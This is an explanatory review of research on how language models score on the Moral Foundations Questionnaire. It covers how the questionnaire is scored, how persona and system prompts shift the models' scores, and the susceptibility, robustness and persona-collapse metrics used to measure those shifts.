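# How personas and system prompts change language models' moral foundations scores

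## What is a moral foundations profile, and how does a language model get one?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a psychological test of what people care about when they judge right and wrong. A respondent rates about thirty short statements. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each of five or six kinds of moral concern, called moral foundations, such as care for the vulnerable or loyalty to one's group. Together, these scores make up the respondent's moral foundations profile.

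Psychologists wrote the test for people and have used it in hundreds of studies, many of them about politics. Since 2022, researchers have also given it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies first train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to behave as assistants, a stage called post-training. A model's scores shift when a researcher tells it to answer as a conservative, a Chinese citizen or a retired teacher. To interpret such a shift, a reader needs to know something about what the scores mean in people and how a language model gets them.

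### The theory and its political pattern

Moral foundations theory began as an account of moral differences between cultures. In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph compared lists of virtues from many societies and periods with evolutionary explanations of social behaviour in humans and other primates. They looked for concerns that turned up widely and for which someone had already published a plausible evolutionary story. Five made the list:

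- **Care** (or harm): compassion for those who suffer, which they tied to empathy and to the attachment between parent and child.
- **Fairness**: justice and reciprocity, tied to the exchange of favours.
- **Loyalty** (or ingroup): patriotism, sacrifice for the group and suspicion of traitors, tied to the psychology of coalitions.
- **Authority**: obedience and respect, along with the duties of leaders, tied to primate hierarchies.
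- **Purity** (or sanctity): chastity, piety and bodily cleanliness, tied to disgust and the avoidance of contamination.

In moral foundations theory, the individualizing foundations are care and fairness, which protect individuals. The binding foundations are loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together.

The theory became famous for its account of political differences. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, asked 1,613 visitors to a research website how relevant fifteen considerations were to their moral judgments. More conservative respondents rated care and fairness lower and the other three foundations higher. A second study asked 2,212 people in the United States to agree or disagree with statements, and found the same pattern. Liberals gave much more weight to the individualizing foundations than to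 the binding ones, while strong conservatives weighted the two groups about equally.

People across the political spectrum still rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not on average dismiss the binding foundations. One of the paper's four studies asked people how much money they would want to break various taboos. Conservatives demanded more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicts. But when the analysis controlled for age, sex, education and religious attendance, more conservative people were also slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness. A conservative profile is therefore fairly level across the foundations, with high scores for care and fairness.

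### The two questionnaires and how to score them

Most model studies use Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), usually called the MFQ-30. It has two parts, each with three scored items for every foundation. In the relevance part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is a relevance item for care. In the agreement part, they rate statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

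The questionnaire has thirty scored items, plus two that serve only to catch careless respondents. An attentive person will give a low relevance rating to whether someone was good at math and will agree that it is better to do good than to do bad.

A foundation's score is the sum or average of its item ratings. Suppose a respondent rates the six care items as follows: emotional suffering 4, caring for someone weak 5, cruelty 5, compassion as the most crucial virtue 3, hurting a defenceless animal 4, and the claim that killing a human being can never be right 1. On the original form, the score is the total, 22 out of 30. Most papers on language models divide by six and report 3.67 out of 5. Neither score shows that this respondent cares a great deal about cruelty but isn't a pacifist.

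*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a revision, the MFQ-2, developed with data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.) The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, as in the item "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income". Proportionality covers reward according to merit, as in "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute". The two are separate scales, since a person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality.

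The MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of its six foundations, and no relevance part. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format because it had made the scores less consistent and had confused some researchers, who used that half of the test alone. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score is again an average. A 3 is therefore the midpoint of the MFQ-2 scale but above the midpoint of the MFQ-30 scale. The old fairness score also has no exact counterpart in the new test.

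### Doubts about the test in human research

If the MFQ-30 measures five things, people's answers to the six loyalty items should rise and fall together, and likewise for the other foundations. Statisticians check this by fitting a five-factor model to the answers and measuring how well it reproduces the correlations among them. A common measure is the comparative fit index, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Researchers usually want at least 0.95. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) collects results from earlier studies of the full questionnaire. The five-factor model scored 0.824 among 26,014 people in the United States and 0.681 among South Korean students, and it scored below 0.88 in every sample listed.

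It is less clear what to do about this. Zakharin and Bates got a good fit with a model of seven foundations and several broader factors, one of which is a general tendency to rate everything highly. The model separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) used answers from 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once the model allowed for the difference between relevance and agreement items, so part of the trouble comes from the format of the questions.

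Comparing scores across cultures is even less reliable. Atari and colleagues report that a study of a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries found response patterns too different for scores to be compared meaningfully, and that raw scores from Iran and the United States were not comparable either. In most samples from outside the rich West, the care and fairness items have especially low internal consistency. A language model differs from an American respondent more than an Iranian or a Korean does, so there is little reason to assume that its score of 4.2 on care means the same thing as an American's.

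Graham and colleagues described the relevance ratings people give when they fill in the questionnaire as "self-theories about moral judgment", which may differ from how people actually judge. The same caution applies just as much to models, whose ratings may differ from the moral judgments they make.

### How a model takes the test

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) follows the usual procedure to test fifteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. A program sends the model a single MFQ-30 item, the rating scale with its labels, and an instruction to begin the reply with a whole number from 0 to 5 and then explain. The program records the number and discards the conversation. It does this ten times for each item, averages the ten numbers to score the item, and then averages the six item scores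 for each foundation.

Costa and colleagues send one item at a time because a model's reply depends on everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier ratings. This differs from the human test, where people fill in the whole form at one sitting. Sending items separately also takes 30,000 requests per model, given thirty items, a hundred personas and ten repetitions.

Some researchers do keep the whole test in one conversation. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) used a related test of 90 short stories about moral violations and ran it in five shuffled orders to even out order effects. Smaller models can struggle with long lists. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) tried all 32 items at once on six freely downloadable models with at most 14 billion parameters.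 Only Google's Gemma 4 gave readable answers under both orderings of the rating scale, for 27 of the items under one and 19 under the other.

Researchers need to ask each question repeatedly because models usually generate their answers with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Studies differ in how many times they repeat each question and how they combine the answers. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 and PaLM, two models from before the chatbot era, each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They preferred this majority vote to the mean because a person could not have ticked an answer such as 4.4. However, a majority vote doesn't show how much the answers varied. Six 4s and four 5s give the same result as ten 4s, even though the answers are almost evenly split in the first case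 and identical in the second.

Andersen and Dichas calculated ratings from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. They averaged the digits 1 to 6 (their Norwegian version starts at 1), weighting each by its probability. If 4 has a probability of 0.6 and 5 has 0.4, the rating is 4.4. This method needs only one request, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides.

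This stage can go wrong in ways that a chart of five scores doesn't show. Some models refuse to rate an item, and others reply in prose instead of giving a number. Costa and colleagues retried such cases, and when a model still gave no valid rating for some item under a given persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results. A more worrying failure is when a model gives valid ratings that don't depend on what the item says. Andersen and Dichas scored the two check items, which 92.2% of their human respondents passed, and three of their six models fell far short. Those three gave flat, middling answers whatever the item was about. This put their profiles close to the Norwegian average on every foundation, so they would have seemed the most human-like of the six to anyone who looked only at the averages.

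Reversing the scale so that 1 meant the highest rating instead of the lowest cut Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the check from 99% to about 30%. The model was evidently responding more to the position of the digits than to their labels. Costa and colleagues used only the thirty scored items, so their data don't include this check.

### Where the persona goes

The input to a chat model normally has two parts, a system prompt followed by a user message. The system prompt contains instructions, usually from the developer, on how the model should behave. A persona prompt is an instruction, in either part, to answer as a particular kind of person.

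Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the MFQ-2 to ten Chinese and ten American models. The system prompt contained a persona, followed by an instruction to respond only with a number from 1 to 5. The user message contained the rating scale and one item. The persona was "You are from China" in one condition, "You are from the USA" in another, and left blank in a third. Nothing else changed, so a difference between conditions in the average of 20 runs can be attributed to the persona.

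Persona prompts vary a lot in length. Abdulhai and colleagues used bare labels such as "You are politically liberal." Costa and colleagues used a hundred character descriptions, each introduced by a line about role-playing. They then calculated how much ratings differ between personas (moral susceptibility) and how closely ratings repeat within one persona (moral robustness). Andersen and Dichas put a few sentences about a Norwegian survey respondent before the standard questionnaire instructions.

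In their prompt without a persona, Haslett and colleagues still tell the model to reply with only a number and ask it to rate how well a statement "describes you or your opinions". In a chat model, "you" refers to the default assistant, the character that post-training has given it. The default profile, measured without a persona, is therefore that character's profile under one particular set of answering instructions, and the instructions can themselves affect the scores.

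### Comparing a model's profile with people's

A model's profile means little without a human profile to compare it with. The people whose scores provide that comparison are called the human reference sample, and the choice of sample matters as much as the choice of formula. The table compares the average default profile of the fifteen models that Costa and colleagues tested with the scores that the original questionnaire form gives for the average politically moderate American, which are converted from totals to averages.

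| Foundation | Fifteen models, no persona | Moderate American | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 3.37 | +0.74 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.42 | +0.99 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.67 | −0.14 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 2.75 | −0.20 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 2.10 | −0.15 |

The simplest measure, the **sum of absolute differences**, adds up the differences and ignores their signs. Here it is 2.22. Abdulhai and colleagues used it to compare GPT-3 and PaLM with nine groups of Americans, Koreans and anonymous internet users, and got values from 0.9 to 7.4. The sum doesn't show which foundations differ or in which direction. Models that undervalued care and fairness by the same amounts would also score 2.22, as would models that were off by a little under half a point on every foundation.

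**Squared error** multiplies each difference by itself before adding, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The squared error for the table is about 1.6, and care and fairness make up 95% of it, compared with 78% of the absolute sum. Like the absolute sum, squared error doesn't show whether each difference was positive or negative.

Both measures also treat the foundations as unrelated, although in people they are not. Among the 1,282 Norwegians in the reference sample that Andersen and Dichas used, those who scored high on care tended to score high on fairness as well (a correlation of 0.61). A model that is high on both is odd in a familiar way. One that is high on care and low on fairness resembles hardly anyone. The **squared Mahalanobis distance** takes this into account:

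d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's list of five scores, μ is the human average, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, which shows how people's scores vary separately and together. Deviations count for less in directions where people differ a lot. The human respondents' distances from their own average have a mean of almost exactly 5, the number of foundations, so a model's distance can be compared with that figure. Without a persona, Gemma 4 scored 3.65 and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 6.26. Many Norwegians are at least as far from the Norwegian average as either model.

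**Cosine similarity** treats each profile as an arrow and measures the angle between two of them, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. It is nearly useless on raw ratings. The two profiles in the table score 0.99, largely because all ratings are positive, which makes the arrows point in roughly the same direction. Haslett and colleagues therefore standardised the ratings first. They subtracted each respondent's average from each of that person's 36 ratings, then divided the result by the spread of that person's ratings. This removes overall agreeableness, so two people get the same standardised ratings if one rates everything a point higher than the other.

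Standardising improves the comparison if a high overall level reflects only a habit of saying yes. But the general factor that Zakharin and Bates found could also reflect some people moralising more about everything, in which case standardising removes a real difference between people.

Dividing by the spread also hides exaggeration, which may be the more serious problem for persona research. A profile that exaggerates the differences between foundations can look almost identical to the real one if its high and low scores are in the right places. In the table, the gap between care and purity is 2.16 points for the models and 1.27 for the moderate American, but after standardising, the two five-score profiles have a similarity of 0.97.

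When applied to averages, all four measures also fail to capture how much people disagree. A model that always returned the average Norwegian's ratings would have a distance of zero but show none of the variation among the 1,282 respondents. The usual procedure also can't show whether a model's answers are related to one another as a person's are. Andersen and Dichas point out that a model that answers each item in a new conversation has no access to its other answers, so researchers need further assumptions to recover from its ratings the correlations between items that define the foundations in people.

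## How much does a persona move the scores?

A model may rate an item 4 as one character and 3 as another because of the persona or by chance. Costa and colleagues built their benchmark to distinguish the two. They tested fifteen models from six families, all released in 2024 or 2025: Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), DeepSeek (V3 and V3.1), Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Flash Lite), GPT-4 (five versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o), Grok 4 (standard and Fast) and Llama 4 (Maverick and Scout).

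The hundred personas come from a large public collection of synthetic character descriptions. Most are a single line about a job or a hobby. They include a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, a jazz pianist who enjoys gospel music and a Chinese retailer who sells on eBay. Few mention politics or religion, so a change in the ratings usually depends on what the model infers about the person.

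### Susceptibility and robustness

Let μ_pq be the average of a model's ten ratings for persona p and item q, and let σ_pq be their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from that average.

**Moral susceptibility (S)** is the typical spread between personas. For each item, the researchers take the standard deviation of the hundred persona averages. They then average the result over the thirty items:

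S = (1/30) Σ_q √[ (1/100) Σ_p (μ_pq − μ_q)² ]

Here μ_q is the item's average rating across all personas. S is in rating points, so an S of 0.8 means a persona's rating on an item is typically about 0.8 points from that average.

**Moral robustness (R)** concerns the spread within a persona. The researchers average the standard deviations of the repeated answers over all 3,000 pairs of a persona and an item, then divide 1 by the result:

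R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ = (1/3000) Σ_p Σ_q σ_pq

Suppose there were only one item and three personas, whose average ratings were 1, 3 and 5. The overall average is 3, so the personas lie 2, 0 and 2 points away from it. The squares of these distances are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. S is the square root of that average, or 1.63. Now suppose the standard deviations of the three personas' repeated answers are 0, 0.5 and 0.1. These average 0.2, so R is 1/0.2, or 5.

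R has no upper limit, and it magnifies differences between models whose answers hardly vary. If one model's repeated answers deviate by 0.02 points on average and another's by 0.01, their R values are 50 and 100, although the two sets of ratings would look almost the same.

### Probabilities and temperature

Ten repetitions give only an estimate of μ and σ. Weighting each digit by its probability, as Andersen and Dichas did, gives μ exactly, and the same probabilities also give σ:

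μ = Σ n·p_n and σ² = Σ (n − μ)²·p_n

In these formulas, p_n is the probability that the reply starts with the digit n. If a model puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the standard deviation is 0.49. It might still answer 4 ten times in a row, and the standard deviation estimated from those answers would be zero.

Those probabilities depend on the temperature setting, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Costa and colleagues set T to 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power. The 60/40 split becomes roughly 98/2, and the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.13. At a temperature of zero, the model would always choose the most likely digit and R would be infinite. R values are therefore comparable only between models run at the same temperature, and a chatbot run at a higher temperature would give less consistent answers than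 the same model did in the benchmark.

Temperature also affects S. A low temperature exaggerates persona differences that change the model's most likely answer and hides those that don't. If a second persona reverses the split, with 40% on 4 and 60% on 5, the two personas' averages at a temperature of 1 are 4.4 and 4.6, only 0.2 points apart. At 0.1 they are about 4.02 and 4.98, nearly a full point apart. But if the second persona had put 90% on 4, the same drop in temperature would have shrunk the gap from 0.3 points to 0.02.

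For five of the models, Costa and colleagues used the probabilities to trace how S and R vary with temperature. They could see only the twenty most likely continuations, so they had to assume a probability for any digit missing from that list. Two different assumptions gave almost identical curves.

### What the fifteen models did

S ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 rating points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest value. R ranged from about 3.3 to 108, and the two Claude models had the highest values.

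The differences between personas are too large to be due to chance. Even an R of 3.3 means that repeated answers deviate by only 0.3 points on average, and averaging ten answers reduces the error to about 0.1. The spread between personas is at least six times as large. At the other end, an R of 108 means an average deviation of 0.009 points. A model would get roughly that figure if it gave the same rating all ten times for 97% of the pairs and was one point off once in ten for the other 3%.

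It would be easy to read "moral robustness" as resistance to personas, but R measures only how repeatable the answers are once the persona is fixed. The results for the six authority items show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Model | R (authority) | Average deviation between repeats | S (authority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
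| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.9 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick have nearly the same S, so their authority scores change by about the same amount when the persona changes. Their R values differ by a factor of more than twenty because Claude's scores vary much less than Llama's when the persona stays the same. The ranking of the two Claude models by R on authority is uncertain, since their R values have standard errors of 28 and 22.

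Some replies did not start with a number, usually because the model opened with a phrase such as "As a ..." before giving its rating. This happened in 1,924 of the 30,000 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 4 for GPT-4.1. Two personas, a researcher who studies moose and a designer of language courses, led to far more of these replies than the rest, and nothing in their descriptions explains why.

### Which personas moved the profile most

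An S of about 0.8 is an average over personas that mostly have no strong connection to morality. Some move the profile much further. For each foundation, this table lists the personas with the highest and lowest scores, averaged over the models:

| Foundation | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.8: a disabled person who relies on a support service | 2.9: a sceptical statistician |
| Fairness | 4.8: an injured factory worker seeking compensation | 3.2: a marketing executive who wants a blog to be less political |
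| Loyalty | 4.7: a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray | 1.7: the same statistician |
| Authority | 4.5: a traditionalist who wants Christmas celebrated only in December | 1.6: a DJ and dancer in New York |
| Purity | 4.4: a deeply religious family member | 1.2: the same statistician |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring personas is about three points for loyalty, authority and purity, but less than two for care and fairness. This may be partly because the average default profile is already above 4 on care and fairness, so a persona can lower these scores a lot but can't raise them much.

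Individual personas move that default profile in quite different ways. The Christmas traditionalist (persona 25 in the benchmark) differs from it by about 1.36 points per foundation on average, three times the 0.44-point gap between the default profile and the average moderate American. The description is of a traditionalist whose only stated belief is that Christmas should be celebrated only in December, but the models answer as someone with traditional views on morality in general. Authority rises by two points, which means the other four foundations move by about 1.2 points on average.

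The football fan (persona 75) differs from the default by about 0.84 points. Loyalty rises by more than two points, which accounts for half of that difference, while care and fairness barely change. The scores reflect a narrower inference, that a member of a hardcore fan group values loyalty to groups.

The statistician (persona 86) differs by about 0.97 points, with the models scoring lower on every foundation by roughly a point each. The persona's description mentions only caution about misinterpreting a statistical technique, which probably led the models to avoid endorsing anything strongly. If so, the shift has little to do with particular moral concerns, and the standardisation that Haslett and colleagues used would remove most of it, because it removes each respondent's overall level.

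The benchmark has no human scores to compare with these, because no one compared the fan persona's ratings with those of actual Galatasaray fans. A high S could therefore mean either that a model accurately reflects how people differ or that it turns a passing detail into a caricature.

### Random personas and inertia

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) seem to contradict these findings. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, they concluded that models keep much the same moral orientation whatever persona they receive. They tested seven models between April and June 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 3 in two sizes. Each model answered the MFQ-30 and a 57-item values questionnaire under 200 random personas, and the researchers repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200.

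A program built these personas by randomly choosing a sex, age, income, education, occupation, ethnic group, religion, country and several other attributes. One is a 33-year-old divorced father who was born in Macao and lives in Italy. He is Black and Muslim, manages a farm, has the highest possible income and has no schooling beyond early childhood. The descriptions contain no opinions, and many of the combinations are rare in real life.

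On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option, and in some cases more than 95% did. Lee and colleagues plotted the answers on a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each persona. Most of each row had the same colour, so the item predicted the answer much better than the persona did.

They summarised the concentration with an inertia index:

I = 1 − H(p)/log₂ 6

H(p) is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over the six options. The index is 0 if a model uses all six equally often and 1 if it always gives the same answer. A split of 60%, 30% and 10% over three options gives 0.50, close to the reported value for fairness.

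A second measure, steerability, compares the mix of answers given with personas to the mix without them. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and rises as they diverge. The results below are averages over the seven models and three sets of personas.

| Foundation | Inertia index | Steerability | Share of answers in the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
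| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

As in the benchmark, personas move care and fairness least. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training makes these values hard to change, since it rewards models for avoiding harm and treating people fairly. That may be right, but their personas also gave the models little reason to change their answers, because details such as being a divorced farm manager in Italy don't imply indifference to cruelty.

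Most of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when one looks at what each of them measured. Take two items and four personas, with invented ratings:

| Item | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C | Persona D | Average | Spread between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| A soldier should obey orders he disagrees with | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

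S is 0.87, well within the benchmark's range. Yet three out of four answers in each row fall on the same option, a higher concentration than the average Lee and colleagues found. A coloured grid would show two clear stripes, because the two items' averages are three points apart, while the personas typically differ from an item's average by less than one. S leaves out this difference between items because it measures the spread separately for each one. A model can therefore have strong opinions about particular statements and still give noticeably different answers under different personas.

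Some of the evidence for inertia is also weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues found that average scores from the three sets of personas correlated at about 0.99 or higher, and took this as a sign that the bias lies in the models. But averages over 200 random draws will be stable even if individual personas give very different answers. Steerability can also miss differences between personas. If a model answers 4 half the time and 5 half the time without a persona, and then answers 4 for every man and 5 for every woman in an evenly split set of personas, the overall mix of answers is the same, so steerability is zero even though the persona fully determines the answer.

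The researchers did find large effects for particular attributes when these had an obvious bearing on the question. They gave the values questionnaire to three models: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command R+. Personas with no religion averaged 2.48 on valuing tradition, while Orthodox Christian personas averaged 4.32. The largest difference between any two religious groups was 1.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The persona's sex made almost no difference to any value, with a d of at most 0.17.

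Other differences between the two studies make their numbers hard to compare directly. The benchmark's models are newer and its personas more vivid. Lee and colleagues left the models on their default settings, so the variation in the models' answers reflects both the persona's influence and chance, which S and R separate.

### When simulated people come out too alike

S is calculated one item at a time, so it also doesn't measure how many distinct sets of answers the personas give. If half of the hundred personas answered 1 to every item and the other half answered 5, S would be 2, about twice the highest value in the benchmark, even though there would be only two distinct sets of answers.

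Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied this loss of diversity, which they call persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and social class to hobbies and criminal record. Four were general-purpose models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and four were built for role-play. The main test was a 44-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers also had answers to it from 2,058 people in the United States.

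They treated each respondent's 44 answers as a point in a space of 44 dimensions and compared the cloud of simulated people with the cloud of real ones in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of real respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.80.
- **Uniformity** measures clustering. A value of 0.5 indicates a random scatter and a value near 1 indicates tight clumps. People scored 0.57, and seven of the models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.
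- **Complexity** estimates how many independent ways respondents differ from their near neighbours. The figure for people was 14.4, and the same seven models scored between 4.6 and 7.3.

The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, had the lowest coverage, 0.06, despite a complexity of 22.3 and no excess clustering. Its simulated people varied widely but didn't resemble the real ones, and the personality traits in its instructions had little effect on its answers.

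When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models gained little coverage or complexity. A researcher can't get a more realistic population just by writing more personas for the same model.

Models that followed their instructions closely also exaggerated them. Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In every model that ranked the personas' traits almost as instructed (a rank correlation above 0.9), the low and high groups differed by a Cohen's d of more than 6, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. The researchers note that personality psychologists consider a d of 2 huge, but that benchmark comes from comparing groups such as men and women. A fairer comparison would sort people by the trait itself and compare the top third with the bottom third. For a bell-shaped distribution, that would give a d of about 4, so the models still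 exaggerate, but by less than the benchmark of 2 suggests.

In the study's moral test, however, the persona seems to have had little effect. The models judged 131 dilemmas, rating whether the narrator or the other people involved were in the wrong. The persona's politics explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. With Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 of the dilemmas.

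This is weak evidence that models ignore political identity. The prompt told the models to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which conflicts with the instruction to answer entirely from the persona's perspective. The researchers also had no human answers to these dilemmas, and politics may not much affect how people judge whether someone was rude to a relative. The result does show that the effect of a persona depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items but used a wider range of answers on the dilemmas than any other model.

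The models also used some parts of a description more than others. Of the introductions they wrote in character, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned political views and 23% social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would have missed indirect hints such as a wealthy neighbourhood. Still, adding an attribute to a persona prompt doesn't guarantee that it will influence the answers.

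These findings raise the possibility that the hundred personas might reduce to a few types, such as the traditionalist and the easy-going city dweller, each with a stock moral foundations profile. The benchmark's two measures can't rule this out. To check, researchers would need to compare the personas' answers to all thirty items at once with those of a human reference sample. Larger models are also worth testing, since Xiao and colleagues included no general-purpose model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

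### Does post-training set R and pre-training set S?

Costa and colleagues found that a model's family accounts for 96.3% of the variance in R and 53.9% of the variance in S, though the result for S was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). They infer that R comes mainly from post-training and S mainly from pre-training, the stage when a model first learns to predict text.

The result for R is convincing as a description, since both Claude models repeat their answers almost perfectly and neither Grok model does. But models in one family usually share more than their post-training, including much of their pre-training data and their basic design, so a strong family effect can't show which of these matters.

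The evidence that family affects S is weaker still. With fifteen models in six families, family would appear to explain about 36% of the variance on average by chance alone. The observed figure is 54%, but if family made no difference, a figure at least that high would occur about one time in seven. With so few models, even a fairly large family effect could easily fail to reach significance, so this result is not evidence that families have the same S.

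Even if model families were shown not to differ in S, that wouldn't by itself suggest that pre-training determines S. Companies also choose their own pre-training data, so one might expect families to differ if that stage determined S. The inference works only if pre-training is much the same across companies and post-training is not.

Model size may also affect S. On the authority items, the larger model has the higher S in the Claude, Gemini and Llama families and among the versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But on the purity items, the smaller Claude and Llama models have a slightly higher S than the larger ones.

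Experiments that change a model's training are more informative than comparisons between finished models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave four models a short round of extra training. Harmful data raised S by 37% to 112%, and even harmless data cut R by 60% on average. Since later training can double S, pre-training can't have fixed it. The fall in R fits the first half of the inference better, because it shows that later training can strongly affect repeatability.

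Xiao and colleagues found that extra training also changes how much personas differ on the personality test. Personas were more alike in CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained to play characters from literature, than in the original model. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the personas used a much narrower range of answers.

The most direct test would measure S in the same model before and after post-training. Xiao and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a model without post-training can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. If its ratings hardly changed between personas, that might be because it never took on the roles.

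## What happens when a model is told that it is liberal or conservative?

Political personas are easier to compare with real people than football fan or statistician personas are, because psychologists have published the questionnaire scores of thousands of liberals and conservatives.

One test is direction, meaning whether a conservative persona scores higher than a liberal one on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on care and fairness. Another is position, meaning whether each persona scores near the average of the people it is supposed to represent. Suppose liberals average 2.4 on authority and conservatives average 3.2. A model that scores 2.0 as a liberal and 4.8 as a conservative has the direction right, but its conservative score is 1.6 points too high, twice the real difference between the groups.

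### Moral words under a political identity

The earliest evidence is about the direction of the effect, and it comes from the words models use. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2023) gave models a short description of an action or situation, a political identity, and a verdict of "moral" or "immoral", then asked them to justify the verdict. Combining 3,000 scenarios with two identities and two verdicts produced 12,000 prompts, which were given to one version of GPT-3, two versions of GPT-3.5, and Meta's OPT-30B.

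Simmons counted moral words in the answers using three published dictionaries that link words to foundations. The effect of the identity was a foundation's share of the moral words in the liberal answers minus its share in the conservative answers. Across four models, five foundations and three dictionaries, 49 of the 60 effects went in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

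Because the shares add up to 100%, the 60 effects are not independent. If a conservative identity makes a model use more purity words, the share of care words falls even if the model writes as many of them as before. The experiment also didn't include justifications written by real liberals and conservatives, so it can't show whether the models used too much or too little of each kind of language.

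A political label can also affect a model's answers when it describes the user rather than the model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a user's stated ideology predicts a model's political stance better than any other biographical detail, including race, gender, age and education. A researcher who wants the model to adopt a persona therefore has to write "you are conservative" and not "I am conservative", since the model may respond to the second by adapting to its audience.

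### A conservative prompt that made GPT-3 less conservative-like

Abdulhai and colleagues used the questionnaire itself, so they could compare GPT-3's scores directly with people's. They told the model "You are politically liberal", "moderate" or "conservative", or gave it no political prompt. The human scores came from three samples, each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives: the 1,613 anonymous website visitors from the 2009 study, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean ones.

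The table shows results for DaVinci2, the version of GPT-3 they studied most closely. Each number is the sum of the absolute differences across the five foundations, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Human sample | To conservatives, no persona | To conservatives, conservative persona | To liberals, no persona | To liberals, liberal persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitors | 1.23 | 2.44 | 4.03 | 2.53 |
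| American students | 2.57 | 2.90 | 4.83 | 2.60 |
| Korean students | 2.57 | 2.97 | 3.53 | 1.63 |

The conservative prompt moved GPT-3's moral foundations scores further from those of conservatives in all three samples, and doubled the distance in the first. The liberal prompt moved its scores closer to those of liberals in all three samples.

GPT-3's liberal and conservative personas ended up about equally far from the anonymous visitors they were meant to represent, so the results don't show that it could play a liberal but not a conservative. The liberal prompt brought the model closer to the anonymous liberals, whereas the conservative prompt took it further from the anonymous conservatives. This difference was largely due to the model's default profile, which was already so close to the conservatives' that almost any large movement would have taken it further away.

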